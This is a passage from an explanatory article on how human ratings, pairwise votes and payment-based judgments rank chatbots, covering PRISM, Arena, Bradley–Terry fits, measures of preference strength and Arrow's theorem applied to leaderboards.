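Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by Pairwise Rank Centrality, which is related to the method Google first used to rank web pages. An imaginary walker starts at any model and repeatedly picks a challenger at random. The walker moves to the challenger with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model, and otherwise stays. A model's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends there.

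With two models, the walker must leave A for B as often as it returns. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the scores, then

$$\pi_A\,P(B\text{ beats }A)=\pi_B\,P(A\text{ beats }B),$$

so a model that wins 70% of the battles gets a score of 0.7. With more models, the method gives the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit if the Bradley–Terry formula describes the votes exactly.

The Bradley–Terry fit and the random walk can rank options differently from the same votes. In the earlier example with options X, Y and Z, the Bradley–Terry fit put Y ahead of X, although X won 60% of the votes between them. The random walk ties X and Y, giving each a score of 3/7 and Z a score of 1/7.

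### How much the order depends on the rule

As a check, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by several other rules:

- the mean score
- the mean after normalising each person's scores
- the average rank among the answers to a prompt
- the average win rate
- Elo scores fitted to all the battles at once, as Arena did
- Elo scores updated one battle at a time, with the battles in two different random orders

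The rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.8 to 1.0 with one another. The top and bottom were fairly stable, but models in the middle changed places. A correlation of 0.8 means that two rules order about 10% of the 210 pairs of models differently, so the mean score and any of the vote-based rules differed on at most about 21 pairs. That 10% is close to the 9% that Peyrard and colleagues found with automatic metrics.

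Part of the disagreement comes from how the rankings are calculated rather than from whether people rate or vote. Updating Elo one battle at a time gives some results more weight than others, so shuffling the same battles can change the ranking. Changing the tie margin also changed the positions of models in the middle of the ranking.

Correcting for how people used the scale made almost no difference, as raw and normalised scores had a correlation of 1.0. Individual scores varied widely. For example, three people who typed "Hello" and got the same greeting scored it 24, 100 and 1. But each model had hundreds of randomly assigned raters, so strict and lenient people were spread across all the models.

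Smaller samples gave much less stable rankings. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the top ten models overlapped heavily. If two mid-ranked models swap places, the swap may therefore depend on who took part as much as on the ranking rule.

### Average rating or chance of being chosen

Kirk and colleagues also measured how well a model would serve a whole population, using its average rating and its chance of being chosen. The chance of being chosen is the share of conversations including the model in which it got the highest rating. With four models on screen, this would be 25% if people chose at random. The most-chosen model among US participants reached 45%, so people still preferred one of the other three more than half the time.

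The chance of being chosen doesn't depend on how strict a rater is, but it reflects only first places. Suppose one model gets 85 on every prompt. On each prompt, one of its three rivals gets 90 and the other two get 40, with the rivals taking turns at 90. Each rival averages about 57, so the first model has the highest average rating. It also wins the pairwise votes, because it beats each rival on two prompts out of three, but it is never chosen because it comes second on every prompt.

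Random groups of participants picked a model for everyone, and Kirk and colleagues measured in two ways how well the choice suited the wider population. Larger and more representative groups generally did better on both measures. The two measures therefore lead to similar conclusions about who should be asked, but they could still rank different models first.

### Why PRISM and Arena disagree

Kirk and colleagues also applied the random walk to Arena's votes for the 14 models that appeared in both datasets. They sampled 80 battles per model pair from each dataset and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, while open models such as Zephyr-7B did better.

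The ranking formula was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. The format could, since PRISM's battles came from ratings and Arena's from votes. But the datasets differed in many other ways:

- PRISM asked for prompts about values or controversial topics in two-thirds of conversations, while Arena had more coding and other practical tasks.
- PRISM paid its participants and recruited them from many countries, while Arena's visitors chose to come.
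- PRISM told its models to answer in 50 words or fewer.
- The Arena votes came from a longer period.

Within PRISM, where the format never changed, topic and participants alone could change a model's rank considerably. Zephyr-7B ranked high in conversations about controversies but not in those open to any subject, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Llama-7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, while Mistral-7B rose seven among those in Africa. Refusing to answer also lowered a score by about nine points on average, which probably hurt cautious models more in PRISM because many of its prompts were controversial.

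### When different people rate and vote

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected real votes as well as ratings. They made two improved versions of Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. Each version generated 64 answers to a prompt and returned the one that a scoring model scored highest. One scoring model was trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings, and the other on its pairwise votes.

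Crowd workers then judged Alpaca and both new versions against DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 prompts. In one evaluation they voted between two answers. In the other they rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted the higher-rated answer as the winner.

| Version | Gain in win rate over Alpaca, votes | Gain in win rate over Alpaca, ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
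| Trained on votes | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The version trained on votes led by 5.9 points when people voted, but trailed the version trained on ratings by 0.7 points when people rated. Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favours the system trained on feedback in the same format.

The human results are too uncertain to establish that people rank the models differently when they rate and when they vote. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap between two win rates has one of about 3. A lead of 0.7 points could easily be chance, and even the 5.9-point lead is only about two standard errors. The order changed more clearly in a test with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a different type of scoring model. In that test, the version trained on ratings led by 5.7 points when the judge rated and trailed by 3.4 when it voted.

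Both columns of the table are win rates, so the study tests how people respond to the two formats, not how average ratings differ from vote counts.

People's ratings and votes conflicted more often on individual answers. For each of 500 pairs of Alpaca's answers, Bansal and colleagues combined ratings from three people and votes from three others. One group of 13 workers gave the ratings, and a separate group of 13 cast the votes.

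| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27% |
| Tie in both formats | 13% |
| Winner in one format, tie in the other | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with 97% when GPT-4 judged first-turn MT-Bench answers.

One pair of answers shows how the two tasks can draw attention to different qualities. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling, and neither answer followed the instructions. Two of three voters preferred the second answer, one of them because it was a riddle and the first was "kind of boring". The people who rated each answer separately gave the first 4, 4 and 5 out of 7 and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the second broke more of the rules.

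However, people can also contradict themselves when the format stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time (74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones). The tasks and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but if ratings and votes match 66% of the time, the mismatches could be mostly noise.

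Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which people saw two answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. Converted into votes, these ratings conflicted with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as direct votes did. Conflicts can therefore arise even when people give numbers both times. Seeing a second answer, or simply judging again, may be enough to cause them.

### Which differences each method detects

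Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared evaluation methods on chatbots that predate ChatGPT. They tested BlenderBot3B, a Facebook chatbot, against three similar models. The first was the same model without a minimum reply length, so it wrote shorter replies. The second was a much smaller version, and the third was trained on Reddit posts but had no further training on dialogue.

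Crowd workers voted on each reply as they chatted, voted between two finished conversations, marked single replies as good or not, or rated a whole conversation from 1 to 5. Smith and colleagues converted the single-reply marks and whole-conversation ratings into win rates by drawing ratings of two models at random and checking which was higher. The table shows how often BlenderBot3B won when workers judged which chatbot they would prefer to talk to.

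| BlenderBot3B against | Votes on replies | Votes on conversations | Marks for replies | Ratings of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Version without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Smith and colleagues suggest that votes detect a difference in length more easily because the worker sees both models' replies side by side. Votes on replies also worked best when one of the models had no dialogue training, perhaps because a nonsensical reply stands out in the middle of a chat. Ratings of whole conversations were slightly better at distinguishing the large and small versions.

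The percentages are not quite comparable, because the reply columns credit each conversation to the model that won more of its replies, which tends to widen gaps. If each reply is counted separately, BlenderBot3B's 93% falls to 82%. The counting rule can also change the winner. Against the smaller model, BlenderBot3B won 52% of replies but only 49% of conversations, based on the same votes.

This comparison also comes closest to a reversal. Over all replies, including the opening greetings, BlenderBot3B won 48% of the votes, but its conversations had a higher average rating, 4.19 to 3.97. Neither result is clearly different from a tie. With an average of about 230 votes per comparison, the 48% has a standard error of about 3 points, and with about 70 ratings per model, the rating gap of 0.22 has a standard error of nearly 0.2.

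### What happened in machine translation

Machine translation researchers switched from rankings to ratings before chatbots became common. At the yearly WMT competition, judges used to rank up to five translations of a sentence, and the organisers turned each ranking into pairwise results. In 2016 WMT also tried direct assessment, in which a judge scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. The two methods ranked the systems similarly, and direct assessment became the official method in 2017.

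In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) later had the same three professional translators use both formats. The translators judged each translation alone, by marking its errors, and side by side with another, by choosing the better one on a five-point scale. The study covered ten pairs of systems that an automatic metric could not clearly separate. Song and colleagues found that the system rankings were stable across formats, even though a change of format should matter most for such close pairs.

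Comparing translations side by side raised agreement between the translators only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.24 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.24 for English to German, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher, at 0.25 and 0.36, when they marked errors while looking at both translations. Seeing a second translation may therefore help more than replacing detailed marks with a vote.

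This is good evidence that changing the format need not change the ranking, but it may not apply fully to chatbots. A translator can check a translation against the original text, while people may want different things from a chatbot's answer. Marking errors is also a more structured task than grading an answer.

### Chatbot studies with both formats

Newer chatbot evaluations collect ratings and preferences from the same people. For *Command A* (2025), a report on a model by the company Cohere, annotators scored each of two answers from 1 to 5, then said which they preferred and whether it was much or slightly better. The report ranks models by win rate, and accounting for the strength of preference did not change the order. This check did not compare the order with one based on average scores.

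*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants for a more direct test. Each person talked with four models side by side, ranked the four conversations, and rated each one from 0 to 100. They also said how much they would pay for each model. The models were versions of Meta's Llama: a standard one, one that received a description of the user, one trained on all the PRISM participants' preferences, and one that also adapted to the individual.

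Both specially trained models beat the other two, and the gap between the top two was small. Ratings and rankings are most likely to disagree on a close pair like this. But participants gave both judgments about the same conversations in one sitting, so they may have made their ratings match their rankings. The design is better suited to testing how averages differ from counts than how people react to each format.

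### How many reversals are there?

To show that ratings and votes put two chatbots in opposite order, a study would need the same people to judge the same answers in both formats. One chatbot would have to lead in the ratings and the other in the votes, both by margins too large to be chance. None of the human results above meets this standard.

In Bansal and colleagues' result, different people rated and voted, and the lead was 0.7 points. In Smith and colleagues' result, both differences could be due to chance. PRISM's rankings disagree on at most about 21 pairs of models, but its votes were converted from ratings. In the GPT-3 story experiment, ratings put Davinci ahead of human writers, while the estimates put human writers ahead, but not significantly.

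These studies could easily have missed a reversal. It takes about 2,500 votes for a 52% vote share to be two standard errors above 50%. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, confirming a 0.1-point lead for the other model by the same standard takes about 800 ratings of each model. Bansal and colleagues had 553 prompts, and Smith and colleagues had about 230 votes per comparison and 70 conversation ratings per model. PRISM has more than 42,000 battles, but only about 200 for each pair of models.

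## Can strength of preference be measured?

In the ten-prompt example, B should rank first only if A's three bad answers outweigh its seven narrow wins. That depends on intensity of preference, meaning how much better a person finds one answer than another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for an AI system that must choose between a safe but mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The right choice depends on how strongly people prefer one outcome to another as well as on which one they prefer.

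Nobody can observe intensity directly. Evaluators infer it from people's responses, and every method needs an assumption to turn a response into a quantity.

| Method | What people provide | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating differences | A grade for each answer | Every step between grades is worth the same |
| Graded votes | "Slightly better" or "much better" | Everyone uses these words for the same range of differences |
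| Vote frequencies | Many plain votes on the same pair | Votes split only because of errors, and equal differences cause equally many errors |
| Trade-offs | A payment, or a choice between gambles | A dollar is always worth the same to a person, or people judge gambles by their expected value to them |

### Differences between ratings

When a person rates one answer 5 and another 3, the difference of 2 measures strength of preference only if the grades are evenly spaced. Comparing two people's differences also requires their scales to match.

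In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected two measures of preference strength for the same pairs of answers. Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the average graded vote. The ratings differed by one point for 58% of slight preferences and by three or four points for 93% of strong ones.

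The two measures therefore mostly agree, but this doesn't prove that the scales have even steps, because annotators could use both in the same uneven way. They also gave both judgments in one sitting, so some may have matched their vote to their ratings.

Rating differences miss small preferences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

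### "Slightly better" and "much better"

In a graded vote, the voter says how strongly they prefer one answer to the other, without rating each answer on a scale. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) argues that people find it easier to say whether a preference is strong or weak than to put a number on it. The analyst still has to decide how much more a strong preference counts than a weak one.

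Developers who train chatbots on graded votes have often chosen by hand how much each grade counts. *Llama 2* (2023), a report on Meta's chatbots, used four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Meta experimented with target gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 0 between the two answers' scores. Another method treats the same four grades as probabilities of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% that the chosen answer is better. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these probabilities to gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. The two methods nearly agree on the top grade, but the second gives the bottom grade about a fifth of the top grade's gap, while the first gives it no gap at all.

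Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the numbers from the votes instead. They use ordinal regression, described earlier for single grades, but here the cutpoints divide the difference $D$ that a voter perceives, with some random error, between two answers. If $c$ is the cutpoint for "much better", then

$$P(\text{A is much better})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(D-c)}}.$$

With a cutpoint of 3, a voter calls A "much better" 12% of the time when the difference is 1 and 73% of the time when it is 4.

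Ordinal regression removes the need for hand-picked numbers, but it applies the same cutpoints to all voters. Suppose one voter says "much better" readily and has a cutpoint of 1, while another has a cutpoint of 3. If the first perceives a difference of 2 and the second a difference of 4, each says "much better" 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes a shared cutpoint would conclude that they feel equally strongly.

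People often disagree about grades. Agreement between annotators on the raw graded votes in HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect and large disagreements count more than small ones. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar votes on each pair and dropping pairs where the votes still varied widely or averaged near zero. Some of that increase is automatic because they selected votes for similarity. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset of 40,476 graded comparisons, reports agreement of 0.890.

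Grades carry information that plain votes lack. Meta trained a model to predict which answer people found more helpful. It was right for 81% of pairs graded "significantly better", 61% of those graded "slightly better" and 55% of those graded "negligibly better" or unsure. However, a pair may be easy to predict because the difference is obvious, even if it isn't important. When AI judges used a similar five-option scale, the extra grades usually made their rankings of models worse.

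Labelers can also indicate strength of preference without words like "much". In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), a labeler who prefers A to B and C to D says which of the two preferences is stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough of these comparisons determine how much a person values each response, up to the choice of zero and unit. That would give an interval scale without asking labelers for numbers, but one person's scale would still not be comparable with another's.

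### Why near-unanimous votes can mislead

An evaluator can also try to infer strength of preference from how often people choose each answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that wins 73% of the votes leads by 1 unit, and one that wins 98% leads by about 4. This works if people make more mistakes on close pairs, and if differences of the same size always lead to the same rate of mistakes.

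Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* where the second condition fails. It uses two pairs of answers. In one pair, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the formula assigns the two improvements the same size.

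This is because the earlier formula for noisy votes depends only on $sD$, the slope times the difference in value. Suppose the spelling error is worth 0.1 points and has a slope of 50 because it is easy to spot, while the medical error is worth 10 points and has a slope of 0.5. Then $sD$ is 5 in both cases, and the better answer wins 99.3% of the votes. More votes would measure this percentage more precisely, but they couldn't separate the size of the difference from how easy it is to notice.

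Gaps inferred from lopsided votes are also unstable. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that Bradley–Terry predictions can change sharply when some vote shares are close to 0 or 100%. For example, if A and C each beat B 98% of the time, the formula predicts an even split between A and C. If A's share against B rises to 99%, the predicted share for A against C rises to 67%.

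An even split can be just as misleading, because the formula treats it as no difference when half the voters may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. In 11% of the pairs in one dataset and 15% in the other, some people significantly preferred the first answer and others the second. In a sample of disagreements they studied by hand, over 75% involved things like the length or complexity of the answers or an ambiguous prompt. Most of these splits reflected different tastes rather than random errors.

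Whitfill and Slocum point out that most datasets contain only one vote for each pair of answers. The analyst therefore can't calculate a vote share for a pair and has to estimate it from votes on other pairs.

The time a person takes to vote might indicate how strong their preference is. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychological research in which people decide faster when their preference is stronger. But some people read faster than others and some prompts are harder, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare times only within groups of similar votes, such as those by one person. In simulations, their method matched a standard Bradley–Terry fit with 61 to 83% of the data. Response times may share the weakness of vote frequencies, since people can also spot a spelling error quickly.

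### What "both are bad" adds

Unlike a tie, a "both are bad" vote records a level of quality, because it means that neither answer is good enough for the voter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, write this as a condition on the better of the two answers:

$$\max(q_A,q_B)<r,$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the quality of the answers as the voter sees them and $r$ is the lowest quality the voter accepts. The vote doesn't measure how strongly the voter prefers one answer to the other. Such votes are common. On Arena, they made up 17.0% of all votes between May 2023 and August 2024, compared with 18.7% for ties.

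Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, use these votes to give model scores a fixed zero. They imagine an extra "bad" model with a score of 0 and set

$$P(\text{both bad})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\xi_A}+e^{\xi_B}},$$

where $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the models' scores. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, two models that both score 0 are indistinguishable from two that both score 3. Here, voters would reject both answers 33% of the time in the first case and 2.4% in the second. Ordinary ties can't fix a zero in this way, because their probability depends only on the gap between the scores.

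However, voters' standards can change. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes between unchanged models. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The rise persisted among repeat voters and when the researchers accounted for measured changes in the prompts. They conclude that people became harder to please, either because they expected more or because they noticed more flaws.

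A "both are bad" vote from 2023 therefore can't be compared directly with one from 2024. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the evaluation to measure how voters' standards change. When they estimated the monthly changes from votes on other models and subtracted them, the average rise for a model shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

The button also doesn't record which of the two bad answers the voter preferred. Chen and colleagues recommend asking voters to choose between the answers and, separately, to say whether the answers are acceptable. Asking about each answer's acceptability would help distinguish the near-unanimous votes above, because a voter would probably accept both answers in the spelling example but only one in the medical example.

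### Gambles and payments

An evaluator can measure strength of preference more directly by asking what people would risk or give up for a better answer. In a lottery question, a person chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble between a better and a worse one. The evaluator varies the odds until the person has no preference between the two options.

In the ten-prompt example, suppose a user is indifferent between B's answer (rated 7) and a gamble with probability $p$ of getting A's good answer (rated 8) instead of its bad one (rated 3). If $u$ is the value of an answer to the user, then

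$$u_B=p\,u_{\text{good}}+(1-p)\,u_{\text{bad}}.$$

If the ratings measure value correctly, the user is indifferent between A and B when A gives a good answer 80% of the time, because 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7, which is B's rating. A gives a good answer only 70% of the time, so this user should choose B. A user who is indifferent at 60% should choose A, even if both users gave the answers the same ratings.

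This method assumes that people take probabilities at face value and meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions described earlier. It also leaves each person's zero and unit arbitrary, so it can't show that one person cares more than another. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices for future work but use willingness to pay instead, asking for the most a person would happily spend to get the better answer rather than the worse one. If the person would pay five dollars for one improvement and one dollar for another, the first counts as five times as valuable.

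### Whitfill and Slocum's theorem

Whitfill and Slocum start with a theorem that no method using only votes between answers can always find the model a developer likes best from a set of possible models, however many votes it has. The theorem assumes that the developer's preferences between whole models meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model B gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more.

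| | Value of A's lead on prompt 1 | Value of B's lead on prompt 2 | Votes | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 5 | 1 | A, then B | A |
| Second developer | 1 | 5 | A, then B | B |

Both developers produce the same votes, so any method that uses only the votes must choose the same model for both, even though A is the right choice for the first developer and B for the second.

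The theorem shows that votes can't always identify the preferred model, but not how often they fail. If one model is better on every prompt, votes are enough to identify it. The proof also assumes that voters make no errors. If people made errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, repeated votes on the same pair would reveal the size of the difference, so Whitfill and Slocum argue separately that the formula is unrealistic.

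*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) credits an earlier paper with showing that votes may not identify the best model, and proves a stronger version of that result for unlimited, error-free votes. In one of its examples, the option with the highest total value comes second on every prompt, so the Borda count ranks another option first.

Whitfill and Slocum prove in their second theorem that, under ideal conditions, a method can find the model a developer prefers by adding up how much the developer would pay for each improvement. The method needs this value for every possible improvement, and a dollar must be worth the same to the developer however much has already been spent, an assumption economists call quasi-linear utility.

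### 25,000 judgments from five people

To try this, Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience judging chatbots. The labelers gave more than 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgments on pairs of answers from Arena and from a dataset published by Anthropic. Whitfill and Slocum reported that naming an amount took about 6 to 10% longer than voting alone. For some judgments, the labelers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money.

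One of the high values, 6.34 after rescaling, was for a question about common data structures in programming. The better answer explained them, and the worse one was only a spreadsheet error message. One of the low values, 0.13, was for two accurate answers about the term "nuclear family", one of which was more formal and informative.

Whitfill and Slocum also use the payments as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. They argue that the model implies a logistic distribution of payments, while the actual distribution had a sharper peak and thinner tails. This argument is weak because the model assumes a logistic distribution for the errors in each comparison and doesn't restrict how large the differences are across thousands of pairs.

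In another check, a model trained on payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on votes. The first model was likely to do better, because only it had been trained on payment amounts.

### Testing payments against choices between models

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each model as a whole. Labelers voted and stated a payment on each prompt, then chose between the two models. The researchers fitted one method to the votes and another to the payments, then checked whether each method favoured the model the labeler had chosen.

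When each model gives one fixed answer to each prompt, the test compares counting wins with adding up differences. The vote-based method favours the model that wins two of the three votes, and the payment-based method favours the model with the larger total payment.

| | Payments correct | Votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 cases | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| The 48 cases where the methods disagreed | 91.7% | 33.3% |

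The percentages in the second row add up to more than 100% because either model counted as correct when the labeler liked both equally. These figures are enough to work out what happened in each case:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both methods favoured the same model and were correct | 318 |
| Both methods favoured the same model and were wrong | 35 |
| Only the payments were correct | 32 |
| Only the votes were correct | 4 |
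| The methods disagreed, but the labeler liked both models equally | 12 |

When adding up the payments and counting the votes gave different results and the labeler had a preference, the payments predicted the labeler's choice in 32 of 36 cases. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about strength of preference. But the two methods agreed in 88% of all cases, so the amounts usually didn't change the result. In another 35 cases, both methods failed to predict the labeler's choice.

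The test may overstate the benefit of payments. A labeler who has just entered three amounts can add them up before choosing a model, which is much harder with thousands of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum also say they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising. If that pilot looked promising partly by chance and its results stayed in the final data, they would exaggerate the advantage.

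Researchers have also trained chatbots on votes and on payments. In a simulation where another model supplied the exact strength of every preference, the chatbot trained on those strengths got average scores about 50% higher than the one trained on votes. This shows how useful perfect information about strength of preference would be, but the simulation didn't test whether people can provide it.

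With the labelers' real judgments, the two chatbots favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% for the one trained on payments and 51.1% for the one trained on votes). Weighting each case by its payment widened the gap, to 56.7% for payments and 52.8% for votes. On cases where the improvement was mainly one of style, the chatbot trained on votes did better, 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, the chatbot trained on payments won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4, and the chatbot trained on votes won 3.8%. With 500 prompts, that gap is only about one and a half standard errors.

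### What the payments leave open

The labelers didn't have to pay the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum would have preferred real payments, but they cite economics research finding that stated and real payments usually differ little. If labelers doubled every amount, the ranking wouldn't change, because every difference would double. The ranking could change if they exaggerated more for some improvements than for others, for example if a labeler named a large sum for correct medical advice because it seemed the responsible thing to say.

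A higher payment may also reflect a higher income rather than a stronger preference, since ten dollars may matter much more to a student than to a well-paid engineer. Whitfill and Slocum reply that money at least gives everyone a familiar scale, and they divide each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation to make them comparable across labelers. They justify this by proving that multiplying all of a person's values by the same positive number doesn't change that person's preferences between models.

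The proof covers one person, but the dataset combines five. Suppose one labeler's payments are usually around ten dollars and another's around one dollar. The first would pay ten dollars for A's answer, and the second would pay one dollar for B's. A leads by nine dollars before the adjustment, and A and B are roughly tied after it. The adjustment is fair if the first labeler is only richer. If the first labeler cares more about the answers, it removes a real difference in intensity, as z-scores do with ratings.

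Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of this problem by saying they aim to satisfy only the developer's preference, not to combine many people's. This is consistent with their theorem, but their data come from five labelers whose judgments matched only about 67% of the time on a small shared set. Each judgment used for training came from one labeler, so the main dataset can't show whether two people would name similar amounts for the same improvement. The theorem about payments also doesn't provide a way to weigh one user's five dollars against another's when a chatbot has to serve both.

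## What do the impossibility theorems say about rankings built from votes?

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it made no sense to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. Around 1950 he asked whether a group could build a collective ranking from its members' individual rankings alone. He proved that no method can do this in every case while meeting a few reasonable conditions.

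### Arrow's conditions on a leaderboard

Suppose every user ranks all the models from best to worst, and a leaderboard combines these rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for such a method. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters.

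| Condition | Users as voters | Prompts or tasks as voters |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for any set of user rankings | The method works however the models perform on each prompt |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | The same |
| Weak Pareto | If every user prefers A to B, A ranks higher | If A beats B on every prompt, A ranks higher |
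| Non-dictatorship | No single user's preferences always decide the order | No single prompt always decides the order |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how each user orders A and B | The order of A and B depends only on which does better on each prompt |

With three or more models, no method meets all five conditions. In the version with prompts, the theorem can apply to a leaderboard even if one judge makes every judgment. If model A is better at coding and model B at poetry, the method has to combine different rankings from different prompts, much as an election combines different rankings from different voters.

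Arena's users compare two models at a time instead of ranking them all, so Arena collects much less information than Arrow assumed. His theorem still applies, because a method that needs only pairwise vote totals could also get them from complete rankings. Such a method therefore can't meet all five of his conditions.

### Majority cycles

The most obvious method puts A above B whenever most users prefer A. Suppose one user ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No ranking agrees with all three results, even though each user's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this majority cycle in 1785.

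Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a real cycle in results from HELM, a suite of tests for language models. They treated accuracy, response time and answer length as three voters, with faster and shorter answers counting as better. On questions about formal logic, the three measures ranked three models as follows:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
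| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Answer length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of 57 subjects, but they had searched for them, so a typical choice of models and measures may not produce one.

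When majority preferences form a cycle, with each option losing to another, the winner depends on how the voting method resolves the cycle. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first-place votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest of the three majorities, puts B first.

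### Which condition Bradley–Terry gives up

A Bradley–Terry fit can't produce a cycle because it gives each model a single score, and numbers always have an order. In the example with three users, each model wins three of its six votes, so all three models get the same score. The fit therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although in each pair one model wins two of the three votes.

If every user compares every pair, the method meets three more of Arrow's conditions. It accepts any set of rankings, although a model that loses every vote has no finite score and is placed last. No user is a dictator. If everyone prefers A to B, A wins more votes than B, because anyone who puts B above a third model also puts A above it. By Arrow's theorem, the method must therefore violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

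Five users are enough to show this. Three rank the models A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 3 to 2 |
| A against C | A wins 3 to 2 |
| B against C | B wins 5 to 0 |

B has seven wins in total, A has six and C has two, so B ranks first. If the evaluator removes C, A ranks first because it beats B by 3 to 2. With C included, the fitted scores put B about 53 points above A on Arena's scale. That gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of 58% for B against A, but B's actual rate is 40%.

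The order of A and B can also change while C stays on the leaderboard, even if no user changes which of the two they prefer. If the two users who prefer B move C from second place to last, A has eight wins to B's seven and takes the lead.

As the earlier proof showed, Bradley–Terry scores give the same ranking as the Borda count. Because every pair has the same number of votes here, ranking by total wins also gives the same order.

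The choice of models in the pool can change the ranking even when all users agree. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which everyone values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the others. A could then win 60% of its votes against B and 60% against C, while B wins 88% against C. The majority favours the better option in every pair, but B ranks first because its average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, whereas A would rank first if C were removed.

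### When a weak model joins the leaderboard

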